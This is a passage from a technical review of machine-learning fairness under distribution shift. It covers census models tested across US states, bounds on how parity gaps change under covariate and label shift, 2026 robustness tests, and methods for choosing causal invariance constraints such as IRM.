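| None | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Recoded features | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
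| Group thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

In their own states, state models were about a percentage point more accurate, with similar or smaller gaps. The results in *Context matters for fairness* (Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi, 2022) seem to contradict this because the study tested each state's model in all the other states. A national model trained without the test state usually had smaller differences in error rates between White people and the two other groups, Black people and everyone else, than the state models did. A state's model is therefore a good choice for that state but a poor one for others. The national model had far more training data, which may explain part of its advantage.

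Correcting the state models for fairness reduced but did not remove their gaps in other states, and it made the two minority groups' false-positive gaps less similar. Even the corrected national model had large gaps for Black people in six states, including Missouri and Montana. Montana's data contain only about 20 Black people, so its gap may be mostly due to chance.

Ghodsi and colleagues suggest predicting such failures from how similar the states' features are. Their summary figures provide little support for this. North Carolina, the state most similar to the others, has an equalized odds gap of 0.35, compared with 0.30 for Massachusetts, the least similar, and 0.17 for Idaho, which falls between them in similarity.

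### Bounding the change in advance

Chen and colleagues calculate how far a gap could widen before anyone deploys the model. Their first bound covers covariate shift, in which people's features change but the outcome's relation to the features and group does not. For two groups,

new parity gap ≤ old gap + Σ over groups g of √(β_g(1 − β_g) × Var(ω_g))

Here β_g is the group's rate of positive predictions, and ω_g is how many times as common each combination of features becomes within the group. Suppose a lender approves 40% of men and 30% of women. In the new state, the combinations that describe half of each group become 1.3 times as common, and the others 0.7 times as common. The variance of ω_g is then 0.09 for each group, so the gap of 10 points could grow to at most 38.

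The second bound covers label shift within each group, as when a disease spreads without changing its symptoms:

new parity gap ≤ old gap + Σ over groups g of (change in outcome rate) × |true-positive rate − false-positive rate|

In the earlier example, a disease rose from 20% to 40% of one group, and the model had a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. The bound is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, which equals the actual gap. If the disease had spread equally in both groups, the bound would be 0.28 but the true gap would be zero, because the formula ignores the direction of each change. Under this formula, more informative models are also more exposed to these changes, since their true-positive and false-positive rates differ more.

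On the census data, a statistical test suggested that features shift most between states, while income shifts most over time within a state. Chen and colleagues therefore applied the first bound to moves between states and the second to moves from 2014 to 2018. The second bound exceeded the actual change, as a bound should, and was of the same order of magnitude. The first bound was useful only for some of the decision thresholds they tried. If the main change over time is a small rise in how many people earn over $50,000, the parity gap cannot move far, which may help explain why gaps were steadier over time.

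Neither bound requires a graph, but the user must know the kind and size of the shift. The bounds also do not cover compound shifts like those in the two medical tasks.

### Tests from 2026

In *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures*, Dentcheva and Tian (2026) trained models on Californian data to predict who has public health insurance, then tested them in eight states, including California. Their risk-averse method, a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), minimizes the average loss plus a penalty for differences between groups' losses. The table shows the lowest true-positive rate among five racial groups divided by the highest, averaged over 100 runs. A value of 1 means equal rates.

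| Training | California | Massachusetts | All eight states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.737 | 0.758 | 0.747 |
| Limited covariance with race | 0.757 | 0.743 | 0.753 |
| EGR | 0.776 | 0.688 | 0.737 |
| Risk-averse | 0.831 | 0.811 | 0.819 |

EGR, the constraint-based method also compared with FairPFN, made the rates more equal in California and less equal in Massachusetts. Risk-averse training produced the most equal rates in every state, for both sex and race. But in the test by sex, it predicted less well than ordinary training in Florida, Georgia and Texas.

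Taturyan and colleagues found a more regular failure in their own test across states. Under two standard fairness corrections, the rate of positive predictions was lower in states with a larger share of White residents.

Neither of these tests included a causal method. Ding and colleagues asked in 2021 how IRM would do across states, and Nastl and Hardt tested it on census data but measured only accuracy. The closest evidence on fairness is the experiment with New York police stops, where IRM narrowed the gaps but lost some accuracy.

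### Choosing the constraint

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) imposes one constraint, that the outcome has the same relation to the learned features in every environment. In 2022, Jivat Neet Kaur and colleagues argued that no single constraint suits every shift, because the right one depends on how the changing attribute is connected to the outcome. They derived the right constraint from a causal graph.

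Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to choose the constraint from data. They consider three, where E is the environment:

| Causal structure | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The outcome causes the features | φ(X) is independent of E, given Y |
| Features cause the outcome, and a hidden factor affects the features | Y is independent of E, given φ(X) |
| A hidden factor affects both the outcome and some of the features | φ(X) is independent of E |

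Replacing E with the sensitive attribute and φ(X) with the prediction turns these constraints into equalized odds, calibration and demographic parity, respectively. These fairness criteria conflict for much the same reason as the original constraints. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients at one hospital and 30% at another, and causes the same symptoms at both. The symptoms satisfy the first constraint, but the third would force the model to discard them because they are more common at the second hospital.

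The method measures how strongly the representation violates each constraint, which gives V₁, V₂ and V₃. Constraint k then receives the weight

exp(−βV_k) / [exp(−βV₁) + exp(−βV₂) + exp(−βV₃)]

As β rises during training, the weight concentrates on the least violated constraint. Behnam and Wang reason that a model can meet the right constraint and still predict well, but that the wrong ones force it to give up useful information.

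With 5,000 artificial records, the method identified the correct structure in at least 95% of runs. It did less well on a standard test with coloured digits, where colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of training cases but only 10% of test cases. Its accuracy was 45%, compared with 27% for ordinary training and 21% for IRM, all below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two labels. Even a method that imposed the correct constraint from the start scored only 10%.

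On three image datasets, the method was two to four points more accurate in new domains than the best alternative. But the researchers chose the strength of its penalty using accuracy in the test domain, which a developer cannot do before deployment. The advantage disappeared in one of these tests when they retrained the whole network.

One collection contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Behnam and Wang held out each style in turn. The method chose the first constraint in two cases and the second in the other two, so the choice depended on which styles were in the training data. A statistical test indicated that none of the three constraints held exactly in any case. Behnam and Wang did not measure gaps between groups, but a developer who used this method to choose between equalized odds and calibration might get a different answer after adding data from one more hospital.
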